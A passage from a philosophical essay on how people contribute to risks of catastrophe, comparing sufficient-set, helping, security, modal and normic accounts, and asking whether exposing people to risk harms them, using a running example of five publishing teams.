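
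### Choosing the level of risk

The test contains a number, *r*, that seems arbitrary. Three publications that are sufficient for a risk of at least 10% are also sufficient for a risk of at least 5%, or of at least one in a million. The choice of *r* doesn't matter for the five teams, because each team passes at every level up to 10% and none passes above it. But it matters for the ten experiments, because six are enough for a risk of at least 5%. At that level there are four more than needed, and the ten teams are like the people with shovels in Robinson II. At 9% all ten are necessary, and each team is like Tom in Robinson I.

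If we specify the level of probability very precisely, everyone can count as making a difference to it. Barry and Øverland discuss this problem for harms that happen. Suppose Bill's and Ben's rocks hit the window together and either rock alone would have broken it. The breaking of the window is overdetermined, but the exact pattern of cracks is not, because one rock alone would have left a slightly different pattern. Barry and Øverland suspect that no outcome in a world like ours is overdetermined if we describe it finely enough.

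The same could be true of a risk. Perhaps a builder with four components would have made a slightly simpler system, with a 9.98% probability of killing everyone. In that case, each team made a difference to whether the risk was at least 10%. If that is always so, it seems we could go back to explaining contribution by difference-making, without mentioning sets.

The difference is real but too small to account for the risk. If each team makes a difference of 0.02 points, the five differences add up to 0.1 points. That leaves 9.9 points that no team made a difference to, although the risk existed only because teams published. We still need the sufficient sets to explain those 9.9 points.

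The arbitrariness is a more serious problem, because a critic can choose *r* to make a tiny contribution look large. Suppose one team runs an experiment with a 1% risk and a hobbyist adds a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The critic can set *r* just above 1%, at a level the two reach together but neither reaches alone. By the test, the hobbyist then contributed to a risk of just over 1%, which is true but very misleading.

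We can avoid this by dropping *r* and measuring how far the probability falls when we take the act out of a set. An act then contributes to a risk if it raises the probability in some set of actual conditions, strictly understood. Removing the hobbyist's act from any set lowers the probability by at most a ten-thousandth of a point. Removing one of the five teams lowers it by 10 points in any trio that includes that team, but does not change it in the full set of five. This revision is close to the probability-raising condition in Fenton-Glynn's analysis, without the requirement of an actual death.

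The revised version doesn't determine how much of the 10% to attribute to each team. To assign shares, we can use a method from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and average the amount each team adds to the probability over every order in which the teams might have published. The third publication always adds the whole 10 percentage points, and each team comes third in a fifth of the orders, so each team's share is 2 points. This division may be useful for splitting the cost of insurance. But in using it we already assume that the teams contributed, so it can't be our reason for thinking that they did.

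### Whether anyone can cause a probability

In the original story the objective chance of catastrophe was zero, so no set of actual conditions was sufficient for a 10% chance. The version with radioactive decay avoids this problem because the 10% was an objective chance that depended on what the teams had done. Fenton-Glynn's models include this kind of dependence by specifying what the objective chances would be if someone intervened to change a variable.

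The 10% in the original story was a relation between some evidence and a claim, and it isn't obvious that a publication can cause such a relation. A publication can also raise an evidential probability without endangering anybody. Suppose an engineer publishes an honest study showing that systems of this type have the flaw 30% of the time rather than 10%. The probability of catastrophe on the available evidence has tripled, but she hasn't made anyone less safe, and may even have made the danger easier to avoid.

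Fenton-Glynn uses a barometer to make a related point. A storm is more probable given that the needle points to "storm". But if we push the needle round with a finger, a storm is no more probable than before. He therefore distinguishes the probability of an outcome given that we *learn* something from its probability given that we *bring it about*, which he writes with the operator "do". In his models these are objective chances, but we can ask the same question about evidential probabilities. If *E* is the evidence available when the builder reached for the switch, we compare

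P(catastrophe | do(three components come out)) = 10%

with

P(catastrophe | do(only two come out)) = 0%,

and use *E* for both. The engineer's study changes *E*, so it can't count as a contribution to the risk. The publications change which of the two situations we are in.

Neither figure changes when a team publishes. On evidence *E*, three components carried a 10% probability of catastrophe whether or not any team released one. The teams caused the situation, and the 10% describes how dangerous that situation was on the evidence. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's example of Xanthippe shows that we can bring something about in this indirect way. The hemlock made Xanthippe a widow by killing her husband, Socrates, without acting on her.

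A bet on Spiegelhalter's covered coin is a closer parallel. While the coin lies under his hand, someone who hasn't seen it stakes your savings on heads. The coin already shows heads, so the objective chance that you will lose is zero. It would still be natural to say that she put your savings at risk, meaning that she placed a bet that, on the evidence, had a 50% probability of ruining you. She did this without affecting the coin. If the bank requires two signatures and three people sign, each signature is a necessary element of a set sufficient for that bet, even though the bet would have gone ahead if any one of them had been missing.

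A drawback of this reply is that whether the teams contributed to a risk, and to how large a risk, depends on the choice of *E*. A spectator who knew that the system was sound could truthfully say that, on her evidence, there was no risk for anyone to contribute to. For a person deciding whether to publish, the evidence available at the time is the natural choice. But that is a judgment about what the claim is for, which no theory of causation can settle.

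### The built system as the effect

If the teams caused a situation, we might leave probability out and treat the situation itself as the effect. The builder did build a system, and ordinary NESS already counts every team as a contributor to it. On this view the teams contributed to a hazard, and the probability that it would kill anyone is a separate question.

For most purposes this is the best reply to the worry about causing a probability. A factory full of flammable chemicals is an ordinary effect, and we can find out who delivered the chemicals without deciding whose evidence to use or what level of risk to ask about. This reply also explains what the four teams did that the fifth didn't, which was to help produce a real machine.

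But we can't always say what counts as a hazard without mentioning probability, because a hazard is something that *could* cause harm. If "could" depends on the hidden facts, the system was no more a hazard than the grass snake. If it depends on the evidence, the system was a hazard because of the 10%, so we are still relying on evidential probability.

Treating the hazard as the thing contributed to also leaves out people who raise a risk without adding anything dangerous, such as someone who disconnects the factory's sprinklers. Calling the factory without sprinklers a new hazard would mean counting a new hazard every time the probability of a fire went up.

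The hardest case for this view is one in which the system never exists. Suppose all five teams publish, and on the evidence there is a 50% probability that the builder will find the money to finish the system. The publications create a 5% probability of catastrophe. The builder doesn't find the money, and nobody builds the system. The teams can't have contributed to a system that never existed, but for some months everyone faced a 5% risk that they wouldn't have faced if the teams hadn't published.

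A defender of the hazard view can point to an earlier effect. Three or more components were publicly available, which was a real state of affairs that could have led to harm, and each team passes the NESS test for it. This works here, but we can always change the story so that the catastrophe fails at an earlier stage. Suppose only two teams publish. A third has a 50% probability of publishing, again on the evidence, and a builder is ready to use whatever comes out. The third team decides not to publish. The actual effect of the two publications is a pair of components that nobody can use. To explain why this pair is a hazard, we have to mention how likely a third component was.

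The hazard view identifies real effects, and probability explains which of them matter and how much. If a dangerous system exists, it's simplest to say that people contributed to the system and then give its risk. The test for probability levels covers cases where nothing dangerous was ever finished, or where someone only removed a protection.

### Acts that raise and lower the same risk

A single act can add to a risk by one route and reduce it by another. Germund Hesslow gave the classic example in 1976, arguing against the idea that causes raise the probabilities of their effects. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, explains that contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. But they are also very good at preventing pregnancy, which is itself a major cause of thrombosis. Among young, fertile, sexually active women who don't smoke, taking the pill lowers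 the overall probability of thrombosis.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman who doesn't take the pill has a 50% probability of becoming pregnant within a year, and that pregnancy brings a 20 in 10,000 probability of thrombosis. Suppose also that the pill always prevents pregnancy but brings a 4 in 10,000 probability of thrombosis by acting on the blood. If there are no other causes, the figures are:

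| | Thrombosis through pregnancy | Thrombosis through the pill's action on the blood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the pill | 10 in 10,000 | 0 | 10 in 10,000 |
| With the pill | 0 | 4 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Effect of taking the pill | −10 | +4 | −6 |

Hitchcock calls the effects along the two routes component effects, and their combined result the net effect. The pill has a harmful component effect of +4 and a protective one of −10, so its net effect is −6. Both "the pill causes thrombosis" and "the pill prevents thrombosis" can be true, because the first can refer to the harmful component effect and the second to the net effect.

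The sufficient-set test for risk detects component effects. The pill's action on a woman's blood is enough for a risk of at least 4 in 10,000, so by taking the pill she contributes to a risk of that size. But she would be in more danger without it. If contributing to a risk were always a reason against an act, following the test would lead her to choose the more dangerous option.

Hitchcock holds that neither sort of effect has a better claim to be called causation, and that we need them for different purposes. He imagines a woman, Carla, who avoids the pill because it causes thrombosis, although she is likely to become pregnant without it. She is mistaken, because a person deciding whether to take the pill should look at its net effect. If campaigners ask a drug company to make a safer pill, and the company replies that its pill already prevents thrombosis, the reply is true of the net effect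 but evades their request. They want the company to remove the harmful component and keep the protective one. According to Hitchcock, manufacturers have largely managed this since Hesslow wrote.

The same distinction applies to people who join a dangerous project to make it safer. Suppose a project has a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe. A new team joins, and its testing lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Its engineers also make the system more powerful, which adds 2 points, so the final risk is 7%. If the team could only join or stay away, the net reduction of 3 points counts in favour of joining. If the team could have done the testing and refused the engineering, the risk could have been 5%. The team then cannot justify adding the 2 points, and citing the net reduction would be as evasive as the drug company's reply.

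Contributing to a risk is not always a reason against an act as a whole. We can use the test to identify the part of someone's conduct that increased the danger, but we also need to ask whether the person could have left that part out. If they couldn't, the net effect should guide the decision.

Some acts create a threat and also remove it completely. In another of Hitchcock's examples, two assassins called Captain and Assistant are hunting a man called Victim. Captain shouts "fire!" and Assistant shoots, but Victim hears the shout, ducks and survives. Hitchcock found that many of his colleagues had no clear intuition about whether the shout caused Victim to survive, and that the rest split evenly. He concludes that nothing important depends on the answer, since we already know how the shout led Assistant to shoot and Victim to duck.

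The question of whether Captain contributed to a risk is easier. If there was a 20% probability that Victim wouldn't hear, and Assistant never misses a man who stays upright, the shout raised the probability of Victim's death from zero to 20%. If Victim was certain to hear and duck, the shout added no risk, in the strict sense of "sufficient". But a bullet still passed over his head, and he would have died if he had missed one word.

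## Making a catastrophe easier to reach

If Victim was certain to duck, Captain's shout added nothing to the probability of his death. Even so, it seems to have brought his death closer, since one missed word would have killed him. Some philosophers explain contribution by what an act could have led to, or by how near it brought an outcome, instead of looking for a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. They had in mind crowds in which nobody seems to make a difference. But an outcome can be near without happening, so their accounts may also apply to catastrophes that never happen.

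### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky's main example is Derek Parfit's case Drops of Water. Ten thousand people in a desert are suffering from thirst. Ten thousand others each have a pint of water and can pour it into a cart, which will carry the water into the desert, where it will be shared equally. If everyone pours, everyone in the desert gets a pint. But one person's pint gives each sufferer only a ten-thousandth of a pint, which nobody will notice, so it's hard to see the point of pouring it.

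Nefsky answers that pouring the pint could help, even if it makes no difference. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out her conditions. Suppose an act of X-ing could be part of what causes an outcome Y. The act could help to bring about Y if and only if, when the person acts:

1. Y might still come about.
2. Y might still not come about.
3. If Y does not come about, a shortage of acts of X-ing might be at least part of the reason.

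Her parking meter example shows why she needs the third condition. A driver has paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, and then adds more coins. The police see that the meter still has time on it and don't write a ticket. The extra coins played a part in this, but they were superfluous because there was never any chance of a ticket for lack of coins.

Nefsky thinks this idea of helping is already part of common sense. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, she imagines someone voting for Clinton over Trump. The voter can think her ballot makes small but real progress towards the result she wants without believing that it will decide the election.

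The conditions concern what is possible at the time of acting, so an act can meet them even if the outcome never occurs. The five teams met them if the builder could still have introduced the flaw after they published, because a catastrophe was possible when they acted and each team could have helped to cause it. If the components already ruled the flaw out, no team could have helped to cause a catastrophe, but a team that didn't know this might still have had what Nefsky calls a subjective reason to hold back.

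But on Nefsky's account, an act that could have helped to cause an outcome did so only if the outcome occurred and the act was part of its cause, so none of the five teams helped to cause a catastrophe. Nefsky also holds that a non-superfluous act makes progress towards an outcome whether or not the outcome occurs, so a team may have made real progress towards a catastrophe that never happened. Her conditions don't provide a way to measure that progress.

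### Machines, spills and single drops

Fanciullo tests Nefsky's account by replacing the other people at the edge of the desert with machines. In One Mechanism, a single machine will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Adding your pint seems pointless either way. Yet the suffering might continue partly because too little water went into the cart, so the account seems to give you a reason to add it.

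A defender can reply that the third condition refers to *acts*, and machines don't act. Fanciullo then describes 9,999 Mechanisms, in which each machine holds one pint and is as likely to release it as a person would be. If only acts count, you have a good reason to pour when the others are people and none when they are machines, although the water and the odds are the same. In Raised Stakes, everyone else on earth will die without enough water, and on this view you still have no reason to add yours.

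In his last case, Slips on Water, the other contributors are people again. They don't intend to give any water, but they are standing on a slippery floor and may accidentally spill their pints into the cart. Spilling is an act, so Nefsky's account treats this case exactly like Drops of Water, but Fanciullo finds it much more like the case with the machines. He concludes that if the identity of the other contributors matters at all, what matters is their intentions. He accepts that this is an appeal to intuition and not a conclusive argument.

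The restriction to acts looks like a mistake when applied to risks. Tom's load is no less dangerous if rain, rather than his neighbours, might supply the rest of the water needed to flood Robinson's island.

Another objection uses one of Nefsky's own standards against her. She has argued that a successful theory must give people a reason specifically for the sort of act that could collectively bring the outcome about. A reason to hold up a supportive sign at the edge of the desert would not meet this standard. But in Drops of Water, there seems to be no principled way to define that sort of act. If it is "adding water", it includes adding a single drop, and single drops from ten thousand people would relieve nobody. If it is "adding a whole pint", it excludes adding nine-tenths of a pint.

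Nefsky's account contains a partial answer. She holds that the reason to help gets stronger as the outcome becomes more important, the possible contribution larger, and the result more uncertain. There is therefore much more reason to contribute a pint than a drop. This doesn't pick out one sort of act, as her standard seems to require, but it may be enough. The same problem would arise for the five teams if one of them published half a component, and a natural reply is that half a component is a smaller contribution.

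### Security

*Reasons for action* (Gunnemyr and Touborg 2022) offers a way to measure progress. In its case Nuclear safety, you and Suzy, engineers at a nuclear power plant, each notice a problem and press a button that shuts down the reactor. Either press would have been enough, but if neither of you had pressed, there would have been a nuclear disaster.

You made no difference to whether the reactor shut down. But two things stood in the way of a disaster, your press and Suzy's, and without yours there would have been only one. Gunnemyr and Touborg describe this by saying that you made the shutdown more *secure*. They define security as follows:

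An outcome that occurs has positive security, equal to the distance from the actual situation to the closest relevant situation in which it does not occur. An outcome that does not occur has negative security, equal in magnitude to the distance from the actual situation to the closest relevant situation in which it does.

An outcome with a small negative security is more secure than one with a large negative security, just as −10 degrees is warmer than −20. In Nuclear safety, we can measure distance by counting how many people would have to act differently. If you and Suzy both press, the shutdown has a security of 2 and the disaster has a security of −2. If only Suzy presses, the shutdown has a security of 1 and the disaster has a security of −1.

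Gunnemyr and Touborg call the set of relevant situations a possibility horizon. It includes at least every combination of the choices open to the people involved, so there are four situations in Nuclear safety. As a rule of thumb, everything that isn't a matter of choice stays as it actually was. You have a reason to do one thing rather than another if it makes a better outcome more secure and a worse outcome less secure.

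The horizon also explains why some people feel that you had no reason to press. They take Suzy's press as given, which leaves only two situations, and the reactor shuts down in both. Within that smaller horizon, a disaster can't happen and your press adds nothing. Gunnemyr and Touborg see the appeal of this view but prefer the larger horizon because, with the smaller one, a group could bring about a bad outcome it could have avoided even though every member did what they had reason to do.

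An action can also raise the security of an outcome that never occurs. Suppose you, Vanessa and Walter each own a boat on a lake. The lake's ecosystem will collapse if two or more of you use a toxic paint, and all three of you use it. Had you used the safe paint, the ecosystem would still have collapsed, but only one more person, instead of two, would have had to switch paint to save it. This would have raised the security of the ecosystem's survival from −2 to −1, and Gunnemyr and Touborg conclude that you had a reason to use the safe paint.

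We can reverse this example so that the harm never happens. Suppose you use the toxic paint, but Vanessa and Walter use the safe one. The ecosystem survives, but one more toxic hull would now destroy it, whereas it would have taken two if you had used the safe paint. Similarly, if you ignore the problem at the plant and Suzy presses her button, you have left one obstacle to a disaster where there could have been two. Gunnemyr (2021) argues in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* that you have a reason to refrain from an act that brings a harmful outcome closer to happening, even if the act doesn't settle whether the outcome occurs.

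Nefsky just asks whether an act *could* have helped, a test that Gunnemyr and Touborg think is too easy to pass. Suppose you and Sally are on a game show, standing on opposite sides of a wall. If you both raise your hands, or both keep them down, you each win a million dollars; otherwise, you get nothing. You both raise your hands and win. If Sally had kept her hand down, keeping yours down would have helped you win, so on Nefsky's account you had a reason to keep it down. But Sally raised hers, so keeping yours down would have lost you the money. Security gives a better answer here because we measure distance from what Sally actually did.

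### Steps and probabilities

Gunnemyr and Touborg remark that, in a deterministic setting, the seemingly simpler view that your press made a disaster less probable gives the same verdicts as ordinary difference-making. If the laws of nature and the complete state of the world fix everything that follows, the chance of any outcome is either zero or 100%. Your act can raise that chance only by taking it from zero to 100%, which means that the outcome would not have occurred without your act. Because Suzy pressed her button, the chance of a safe shutdown was already 100%, so your press couldn't raise it.

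This is correct for objective chances, but evidential probabilities can lie between zero and 100% even when everything is settled, as with Spiegelhalter's coin. If you thought there was a 20% probability that Suzy would miss the problem, then on your evidence your press lowered the probability of a disaster from 20% to zero. The test for probability levels also uses evidential probabilities, so determinism doesn't reduce it to difference-making.

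Security has its own weakness in that it ignores how likely each step is. One more toxic hull is the same distance away whether Walter is holding a tin of toxic paint or has sworn never to touch it. Hindriks avoids this weakness in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* by arguing that people are obliged to contribute to a good outcome only if their prospect of helping is good enough and they can increase the outcome's probability to an appropriate extent.

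Gunnemyr and Touborg object to an account of reasons built on Hindriks's ideas. Suppose none of the three boat owners is willing to use the safe paint. Then none of them has a good prospect of helping to save the lake, so the account implies that none has a reason to use the safe paint and that their shared unwillingness excuses them all. The objection is strong against an account of what people have reason to do, but weaker against an account of how much danger the lake was in, because other people's intentions are clearly relevant to that danger.

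### Being decisive in a nearby case

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin use a related idea in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) to discuss when someone shares responsibility for another person's wrong. On their account, it can be enough that a contribution was *potentially essential*, meaning that the wrong would have depended on it in some course of events close to the actual one. The contribution need not have been necessary for the wrong as it actually happened.

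Robinson would have drowned even without Tom's load, for example, but the load would have been decisive if eleven of the other fifty people had stayed at home. If some of them nearly did stay at home, his load was potentially essential, but if all fifty were certain to come, the scenario in which it is decisive may be too remote to count.

This condition is stricter than Nefsky's in one way. If no single pint ever makes a noticeable difference in Drops of Water, then no pint is decisive in any course of events. So no pint is potentially essential to relieving anyone's thirst, although each could help on Nefsky's account. This difference matters less for the many catastrophes that have thresholds.

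We can extend the idea to a catastrophe that never comes by dropping the requirement that the wrong occurred. A team's publication was then potentially essential to a catastrophe if, in some nearby course of events, exactly two other teams published and the system had the flaw. In the earlier example with independent teams, such courses of events had a total probability of 1.5%. But the publication was potentially essential if even one of them was near enough, whatever their total probability, so potential essentiality is a poor guide to the size of a contribution. The game show is also a problem for this account, as it is for Nefsky's, because keeping your hand down would have been decisive in a nearby course of events.

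### A lottery and a loaded revolver

Two catastrophes can be equally improbable even though one is nearer, in the sense that less would have to change for it to happen. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a bomb that will explode if a particular set of numbers comes up in the next national lottery draw, where the odds against this are fourteen million to one. He compares it with a bomb that has the same odds of exploding, but only if several bizarre events all happen, such as a hopeless horse winning a famous race by a huge margin. The lottery bomb seems riskier to him because a slightly different tumble of the balls would set it off, whereas a great deal would have to change to set off the other.

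Pritchard concludes that the risk of an event depends on how much the actual world would have to change for the event to happen. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) calls this the modal conception of risk and contrasts it with the orthodox view that risk depends on probability.

The modal conception is attractive to anyone puzzled by pure risks, because whether a disaster nearly happened is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on what anybody knew. If the builder almost typed a number that would have created the flaw, the world came close to a catastrophe, even if a spectator knew that the finished system was sound.

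The modal account also has the odd consequence that any event that happens was at the maximum possible risk of happening, because no world is closer to the actual world than itself. Suppose an engineer inspects a sturdy bridge and tells you that the risk of collapse is low. If a freak accident then destroys the bridge, the account implies that her advice was false, however good her evidence was. Pritchard has replied to an objection from Ebert and colleagues, but *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) argues that the objection still stands. In a 2026 talk, also titled *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert again concludes that the modal conception is ill-suited to the roles that a notion of risk has to play. Di Yang argues that modal accounts of luck ultimately reduce to probability, in which case nearness would not be a separate measure.

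A third conception depends on what would be normal. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, compares making toast with a version of Russian roulette. Someone picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The probability of killing him is 1 in 600,000, and adding more revolvers could make it lower than the probability that your toaster starts a fire and kills your neighbour. Yet nobody would equate this game with making toast.

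Smith explains the difference by whether a death would call for a special explanation. A death from a revolver would not, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and all the chambers were equally normal places for it, just as all sequences of lottery numbers are equally normal. A fatal toaster fire would need an explanation such as faulty wiring and an owner who was out of the house. On what Smith calls the normic account, which ranks possible situations by how normal they are, the risk of a harm is higher the less abnormal it would be for the act to lead to it. The normic risk is at its maximum if harm occurs in some of the most normal situations in which someone performs the act, however many revolvers there are.

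Smith thinks that the probabilistic and normic conceptions of risk are both legitimate, and he uses the normic one to work out when imposing a risk infringes somebody's rights. For the question of contribution, the normic account has an important limitation, because normic risks don't accumulate. Smith shows that if it would be fairly normal for *someone* in a group to suffer harm, it must be fairly normal for some particular member to suffer harm.

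The same reasoning applies to experiments. If each experiment could cause a catastrophe only through some abnormal failure, it would also be abnormal for at least one of them to cause a catastrophe. Consider again five hundred independent experiments, each with a 1% probability of catastrophe. If failure is equally abnormal in each, the five hundred together carry no more normic risk than one, although the probability that at least one causes a catastrophe is 99.3%. Normality may help explain why some risks are more objectionable than others, but these teams must also contribute to something other than normic risk.

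### Four ways to publish

We will compare the accounts with the last section's test of whether an act was part of a set sufficient for a given probability of catastrophe. To be generous to the accounts based on possibility, we will assume that a flawed system counts as a relevant and nearby possibility, even though the actual system would be sound.

| Case | Could the act have contributed to a catastrophe? | Did it bring a catastrophe closer? | Did it contribute to a probability of catastrophe? |
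|---|---|---|---|
| One of five teams that all publish | Yes | No | Yes, 10% |
| One of two teams that publish, when a third has a 50% probability of publishing but doesn't | Yes | Yes | Yes, 5% |
| One of two teams that publish, when the others could but certainly won't | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fifth team whose upload fails after four others publish | Yes | No | No |

If we include every choice that the teams could have made, the first column of answers applies to both helping and potential essentiality. All the answers are "yes", so these accounts can't distinguish the four teams that supplied parts from the fifth, whose file the server destroyed.

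The surprising answer is the "no" for the original five teams. When all five publish, a catastrophe is one change away, because the system lacks only the flaw. If one team had held back, the other four would have been enough, so a catastrophe would still have been one change away. No single publication brought it closer. For the same reason, your pint is useless in One Mechanism, where everything depends on one machine. Under Gunnemyr and Touborg's rule of thumb, if we hold fixed that the flaw is missing, there is no catastrophe within the horizon, so again no team brought one closer.

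The idea of security works better if we apply it to the risk, which the teams did bring about. With all five teams publishing, three would have had to hold back to prevent the 10% risk. If one had already held back, only two more would have had to. So each team made the risk more secure, although none brought the catastrophe closer.

An agent can make a risk more secure without contributing to it. Consider again the laboratory whose rival would otherwise run the same experiment. The rival's readiness makes the risk more secure, because both laboratories would have to change their plans to remove it. But the rival does nothing to produce the risk. On Touborg's theory of causation, a cause must both make its effect more secure and be connected to it by a genuine process, and the rival meets only the first condition. Making the risk more secure may still give the rival a reason to stand down,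 since a risk with a backup is harder to stop.

The modal and normic conceptions also disagree with the probability test about how much risk the 10% chance involved. Suppose the builder had drawn a start-up number from one to ten, and only a seven would have produced the flaw. A seven would have been as normal as any other number and only a small change away, so the risk was high on both conceptions. If the flaw had instead required a series of strange failures during inspection, with a total probability of 10%, the normic risk would have been lower, and the modal risk probably would have been too. Or suppose the system would have been flawed only if a mathematical conjecture were false, and experts gave this a 10% probability. If the conjecture is true, it could not have been false, so no possible change would have led to the flaw and the modal risk was zero. A team that wanted to know how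 likely its work was to kill everyone would have had the same answer in all three cases.

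## Whether exposing people to a risk harms or wrongs them

The five teams contributed to a 10% probability that everyone would die, but it isn't obvious what was bad about that probability. Everyone lived, and if the builder had kept quiet, nobody else would have noticed anything.

The simplest answer is that being at risk is itself a harm. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, calls this the Risk Harm Thesis and argues against it. If the thesis is true, the teams contributed to about eight billion harms that actually occurred, each smaller than a death, even though they contributed to no deaths.

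The thesis that risk is a harm also matters in practice, because many people think that the state may restrict our liberty only to prevent harm to others, and that victims can claim compensation only if somebody harmed them. If risk is a harm, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still harmed the people she nearly hit, and may owe them compensation.

### Three arguments that risk is a harm

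We can test the arguments on a case from *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022). A woman is asleep when her housemate plays Russian roulette with her. The gun doesn't fire, and the housemate never does it again. We add that the woman never finds out. Did the housemate harm her?

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, begins with more ordinary dangers, such as a driver speeding down a street where children are playing and a doctor operating while drunk. In outline, her argument is:

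1. People prefer not to face unwanted risks of harm, and they have a legitimate interest in avoiding them.
2. Someone who imposes such a risk on them frustrates this preference, whether or not the risk leads to anything.
3. Frustrating the preference makes people worse off, which is to harm them.
4. So imposing an unwanted risk on people harms them.

Finkelstein's main example is an airplane whose owner has neglected to repair the engine. During the flight, the passengers belong to a group with a higher death rate than people in sound airplanes, and they would rather not belong to it. She calls this a risk harm, as opposed to the outcome harm of a crash, and thinks a safe landing doesn't cancel it.

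The legal philosopher John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy instead. He relies on Joseph Raz's view that people can direct their own lives only if they have enough acceptable options to choose from:

1. An autonomous life requires an adequate range of acceptable options.
2. Imposing a risk on someone can make some of her options unacceptable, just as a hidden trap makes it unacceptable to step in a certain place.
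3. So imposing a risk on someone can reduce her autonomy, even if she doesn't know about the risk and it comes to nothing.
4. Reducing her autonomy sets back one of her interests, and this is a harm, though not a material one.

Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) describes Oberdiek's example of a car model whose red cars all explode in use and whose blue cars never do. A buyer who doesn't know this still has fewer acceptable cars to choose from. Steigleder reads Oberdiek's earlier work as denying that risks are harms, but Rowe and Bowen both read his later work as defending the claim that they can be.

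Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, defends a narrower claim, about risks that one person deliberately imposes on another without consent:

1. People have an interest in dignity, which means that others should treat them as having moral worth.
2. Someone who deliberately puts another person at risk in order to harm her, and without her consent, denies her that worth.
3. Setting back a person's legitimate interest harms her.
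4. So deliberately imposing a risk in this way harms her.

Placani distinguishes this from a case in which Martin, the organiser of a drag race, puts obstacles on the track to make the race more exciting. He increases the danger on purpose, but he would be devastated if anyone got hurt. She thinks acts like Martin's can be wrong too, but her argument is about people who want the harm to happen. So it doesn't apply to the five teams unless they published in order to kill people.

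### Someone who never finds out

The most obvious way a risk can make someone's life worse is by frightening them. Kritika Maheshwari denies that a risk is itself a harm, but accepts that risks sometimes cause fear, anxiety or costly precautions. The sleeping woman experiences none of these, so if they were the only harms involved, her housemate did not harm her.

Even when people are frightened, the risk may not be the cause. In one of Maheshwari's examples, a pedestrian faces a one in a thousand chance of being hit by a car, but she is terrified because she thinks the chance is one in two. Her mistake may explain her distress better than the risk does. Basing the objection to the five teams on fear would also imply, oddly, that the teams would do less harm if they hid the danger from everybody.

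Finkelstein's argument is stronger in the case of the sleeping woman, because a preference can go unsatisfied without our knowing it. But most of us want to avoid risks only because we want to avoid the harms they threaten. Bowen compares this with Dan, who wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he doesn't go skiing, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, the sleeping woman wants to avoid the risk only because she wants to avoid being shot. Since nobody shot her, being at risk did her no harm.

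Bowen allows that someone might want to avoid risk for its own sake. Finkelstein's argument would then imply that the housemate harms that person but not someone who only wants to avoid being shot, which is hard to believe. A newborn baby has no preferences about risk, yet playing Russian roulette with a baby is no more acceptable than with an adult. Zhou (2024) defends a desire-based account in *Undesirably risky affairs*, while acknowledging that it is widely unpopular.

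Maheshwari also objects that the size of a risk depends on how we describe it. The same passenger might face a 50% risk as someone in a defective airplane and a 5% risk as someone flying on a Thursday. If she minds a 50% risk but not a 5% risk, the flight seems both to harm her and not to harm her. This is a problem if risk is just the frequency of deaths in some group. It is less serious if risk is evidential probability, because the evidence of the defect still counts when we describe her as flying on a Thursday.

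Oberdiek's argument is harder to apply to the sleeping woman. She isn't choosing anything while asleep, so it's unclear which option the housemate takes from her. A review on the legal website Jotwell of Oberdiek's article raises a similar problem, using the case of someone who keeps eating dinner while an unseen gunman pulls the trigger and nothing happens. Once the danger has passed, the diner has all the options he had before.

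A reader's comment on the review compares two ways of endangering a man in a chair. A gun aimed at him will kill him only if he stays in the chair, so it removes only the option of staying. A contraption that will kill him if he moves removes every option except sitting still. If he intends to stay in the chair, the gun is much worse for him, although it removes fewer options.

The comparison with traps also leaves out how likely the harm is. Maheshwari imagines a trap outside your door that works one time in two, and another that works one time in two hundred. Both make it possible that you will be caught, and Oberdiek holds that this possibility is what matters for autonomy. His argument therefore seems to imply that the two traps harm you equally. The comparison also doesn't fit the five teams very well, since people can walk around a trap, but no choice would have been safer than another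 if the system was going to kill everyone.

Placani's argument is right about the sleeping woman if the housemate meant to kill her, because a person can deny someone's worth while she is asleep. But Rowe doubts that the risk is what sets back her dignity. In his example, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who doesn't see her. She wants to kill him and thinks one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but it holds a blank. She shows Adam the same contempt as she would with a live round. So if contempt is a harm, it is a different harm from being at risk.

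### Why a probability might not harm anyone

These objections apply to particular explanations of why risk is harmful. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry gives a more general reason for thinking it isn't, which Steigleder illustrates with a toxin. Suppose we know that a quarter of the men who breathe it at work will become seriously ill. If the toxin makes a man ill only when his body has certain characteristics, each worker is already certain either to become ill or not to. The 25% is the share of the group with those characteristics. A worker who lacks them loses nothing by belonging to a group in which other men have them.

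Perry later modified this position in light of work by Peter Railton. The toxin might leave a hidden change in every worker's body, so that less would have to go wrong later for them to become ill. Steigleder thinks such a change is a harm, and that seems right. But it is a harm because the workers' bodies have changed, and the five teams' system changed nobody's body.

Perry's argument also assumes that the outcome is already settled. He tends to think that randomness among subatomic particles makes no difference to larger events, but a device that responds to radioactive decay is designed to let that randomness affect them. In the version of the five-team story with such a device, it was not settled in advance who would live or die.

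Rowe's argument is meant to cover both kinds of risk. He starts with risk as somebody's degree of belief. Beth thinks there is a one in six chance that she will kill Adam, but a belief in her head doesn't do anything to him. Rowe notes that Tom Parr and Adam Slavny make the same point about many pure risks.

To examine risk as objective chance, Rowe imagines that Beth has a machine that contains twenty numbered balls and is connected to a gun pointed at Adam. The gun fires if the machine draws number 13. If the risk harms Adam, it must do so while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk before Beth starts the machine, and the outcome is settled once a ball has been drawn.

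Now suppose a perfect predictor predicts that number 13 won't come up. Someone who looked after Adam's interests and knew about the prediction wouldn't pay anything to stop the machine. But if the risk were a harm in itself, it would be worth paying something to remove it.

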